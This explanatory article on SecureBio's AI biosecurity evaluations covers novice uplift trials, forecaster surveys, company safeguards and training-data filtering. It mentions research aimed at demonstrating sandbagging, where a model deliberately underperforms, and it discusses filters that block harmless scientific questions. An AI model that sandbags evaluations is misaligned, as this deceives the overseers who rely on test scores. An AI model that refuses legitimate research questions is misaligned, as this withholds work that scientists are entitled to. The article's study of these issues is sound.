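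MATS's *SecureBio AI* also lists Peneder as one of five mentors, including Cai, on a research stream that proposes to work on this problem. One of the stream's example projects is to formalise "scientific ideation in an empirical field" so that evaluators can assess hypotheses from people and language models for qualities such as novelty and plausibility. The proposal isn't Peneder's alone, since MATS gives the same list of projects on a version of the page that names only his colleague Nelly Mak.

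The proposal doesn't explain who would judge novelty or plausibility. If the judges are experts, the ground-truth problem returns, because they may not recognise a good idea that is beyond them. Clear criteria could still make their judgements more consistent, and researchers could test the criteria on old hypotheses whose outcomes they already know.

The stream's other example projects cover threat models, the side effects of removing knowledge from models, and ways to compare companies' safety filters. The stream also seeks fellows who can help demonstrate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging could be especially hard to detect in a model that outperforms experts, because testers would have little idea what score to expect.

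### The Pivotal project

Peneder and Jasper Götting offered to mentor a project called "Building next-generation evals for AIxBio" at Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week AI safety fellowship in London. The programme ran from 9 February to 10 April 2026, according to Harvard's careers service. Fellows work full-time with a mentor, and most write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages.

Götting has a background in laboratory virology. MATS lists a doctorate from Hannover Medical School and a fellowship at Convergent Research, where he worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light. He joined SecureBio in the spring of 2024 to co-lead the Virology Capabilities Test and then became head of AI research. He now directs the AI group and is responsible for the work on models that outperform experts, including any benchmark Peneder is building.

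The title could cover prediction tests, agentic evaluations or something else. Pivotal Research's announcement doesn't describe the project or name any fellows. It came out while applications were still open, so it doesn't show that anyone took the project on.

If someone did, the results may not appear under Peneder's name, because fellows keep ownership of their research. The results may also be recent, because Pivotal Research offers strong projects up to six months of further funding. A fellow who finished the programme in April and received the full extension would have worked on the project until October 2026.

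## What the scores say about biological misuse

SecureBio is concerned that AI models could give more people the expertise needed to cause a pandemic. A model might make it easier to reconstruct a known dangerous agent or supply insights that help someone develop a new one, and SecureBio aims to measure both risks. Peneder himself has said only that he builds evaluations of biological risk, and his colleagues have made the public case for concern.

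### From a score to an attack

An attack requires much more than a model with a high score. Someone has to want to cause mass harm, get access to such a model and get past its safeguards. They also need materials, equipment and the skill to use them.

SecureBio's tests cover only parts of the risk of biological misuse: troubleshooting in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), design work and DNA screening in ABC-Bench, and refusals in BioTIER. None of them measures intent or whether a person could carry out the model's advice by hand. Mueller and Donoughe concede that it "remains an open question" how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

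Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the number of steps in a biological attack makes it less likely to succeed. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack succeeds 0.5^7, or about 0.8%, of the time. Olvera thinks that models help with research and planning, but that most of the other steps are physical, and help with a few of them would leave the overall odds very low.

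The same arithmetic can make small improvements look alarming. If a model raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the whole chain would work 8% of the time, about ten times as often as before. The calculation also assumes that each step is tried once and that the steps are independent. A group that can repeat failed steps has better odds. So does a skilled team, because people who manage one step will often manage the next.

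Luca Righetti explains in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that companies could once cite a model's poor results as a reason to rule out serious risk. They can no longer do this because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. High scores alone don't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory, so researchers have to observe people attempting lab work with it.

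### A trial in a real laboratory

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI models, so that the groups differ in ability and experience only by chance. The control group can still use the ordinary internet. The researchers choose the main measure of success beforehand, because a trial with many tasks and sub-steps will nearly always contain some comparison that favours one side, and they could otherwise pick that one after seeing the results.

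*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a relatively safe virus that can't replicate on its own, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus.

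Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 had the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the team blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

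Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

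The individual tasks give a slightly better picture of the models, as the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* show:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant in the full sample. The difference for growing cells came close, and people with models finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They used this analysis because so few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the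 outcome they had registered. It does make a very large average effect unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

The participants sent their models 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a picture, and the heaviest users were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

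Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, says four new frontier models came out while it was running. He would like a new trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI models when all the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of tasks, including VCT, ABC-Bench and World Class Biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The team randomly assigned another 47 people, who had a scientific background and could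 program, to work with or without models, typically on one long coding task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the underlying rates as 17% with models and 5% without. The ratio of those rates is only 3.4, and rounding can't explain the difference, so the published figure is probably an odds ratio or an estimate adjusted for the mix of people and questions. Novices with models still got most answers wrong, though experts also do badly on these tests.

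On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, the novices using models outscored the experts. On VCT, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so any extra time the novices had would have given them an advantage.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on VCT alone, but the novices had older ones. OpenAI's o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% alone, still well above the novices' 28%. The novices therefore either failed to get the right answers out of the models or failed to recognise them.

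This study was less strict than Active Site's trial. The ten people who did the written tasks switched conditions by a fixed rule rather than at random, and participants knew when they were supposed to do better. Several authors also helped build the tests. I would take the direction of the result more seriously than the exact multiple, because those weaknesses alone can't easily explain the direction.

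Zhang and colleagues also asked about safeguards, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work. Active Site had switched the filters off, which could have made the models seem more helpful in its trial than they would be in normal use. The survey suggests that the filters of the time might not have made much difference, although a person answering test questions may trigger fewer refusals than someone planning an attack.

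### Missing skill or bad advice?

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer technology can't explain why the gains were so much larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. The need for hands-on skill is an obvious possible explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to judge their health by eye, more easily from a demonstration than from text. Models have a related weakness in written tasks. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test from the laboratory software company Benchling, they did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse when a task needed an expert's intuition about the best approach.

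Donoughe thinks scientists exaggerate how much of their expertise is tacit. He reports that when SecureBio studied the question, scientists overestimated their own abilities, how much they agreed with each other and how hard it was to put their knowledge into words. If he is right, AI models could learn much of what scientists now regard as intuition. However, he gives no figures, and people who read a description of a manual skill still need practice to perform it.

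Some laboratory skills may not take long to learn, though. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others, 2026) sorts these skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to run a protocol from start to finish takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The paper accepts that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills.

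Active Site's results fit part of this account. Over half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult. But at most 18% of either group completed the DNA task or the virus task, even with eight weeks and all the equipment. Skills that are easy to learn separately may be much harder to combine.

A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND suggests that many participants failed before their manual skill mattered. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before joining the pieces, and a model could in principle make those choices for them. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the chats and laboratory notebooks of the group with models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but many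 of them had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded at the task.

The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, which is twice the actual rate.

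That estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even with the right inputs, 17 of the 29 failed to produce the virus. So the reanalysis is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show that laboratory skill no longer matters.

Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. People still had to build it, stock it and deal with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

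Donoughe expects controlled trials to overestimate performance in some ways and "badly underestimate it in others". He doesn't list the ways, but Active Site's trial has examples of both. It supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Righetti adds that people may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

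The trial also leaves out experts, who could be a greater concern because they already have the skills novices lack. Righetti considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit such teams and to define success at original research.

### What the forecasters expected

Most forecasters overestimated how much the models would help. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants would complete the core sequence.

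| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They expected 7% of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. If instead 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the overall risk much less than fivefold.

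Experts in an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), gave more weight to benchmark scores. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on VCT. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do it in April 2025.

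Yet the later panel, surveyed months after o3 had passed that mark, still gave a baseline estimate of 0.3%. The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, and some of the later panel may not have known about o3's score. Even so, the 1.5% is hard to treat as a measure of today's risk. Experts may be more alarmed by a hypothetical test result than by the same result once a model has achieved it and nothing has visibly changed.

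### Thresholds and safeguards

AI companies use biology scores to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Mueller and Donoughe say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk frameworks. A company typically describes a capability threshold in advance and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches it.

Companies have also acted without knowing whether a model had reached a threshold. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that this decision was based partly on Anthropic's trials, which found notable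 uplift in planning how to acquire such weapons.

Acting under this kind of uncertainty makes sense if safeguards take a long time to build. Righetti argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need, and should think in advance about which results would trigger their use. Outsiders seldom get to check a company's reasoning in full. As an exception, SecureBio's Andrew Liu reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called his review the first of its kind, a description reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

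The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in a later edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

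SecureBio also helps developers keep dangerous material out of training data. Mueller and Donoughe report that it supplied datasets and lists of hazardous biological topics, which were used in designing several frontier models. Excluding the material leaves a model with less to reveal, whereas training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, where a persistent user may get it out. A model trained without the material might still make use of a document that a user supplies.

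Filtering the training data also affects legitimate users. A company can exempt a verified vaccine researcher from a filter on the model's answers, but it can't easily add knowledge that the model never learned. Much of virology is dual-use, so a longer list of forbidden topics will probably remove more information that researchers need. Mueller and Donoughe say their approach preserves beneficial capabilities, but give no measurements. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and compare them on both ordinary virology and hazardous topics.

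Filters on a model's answers have a similar drawback when they block harmless scientific questions. Righetti thinks companies can reduce these errors by introducing safeguards early and learning from customers' complaints. He expects the errors to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.
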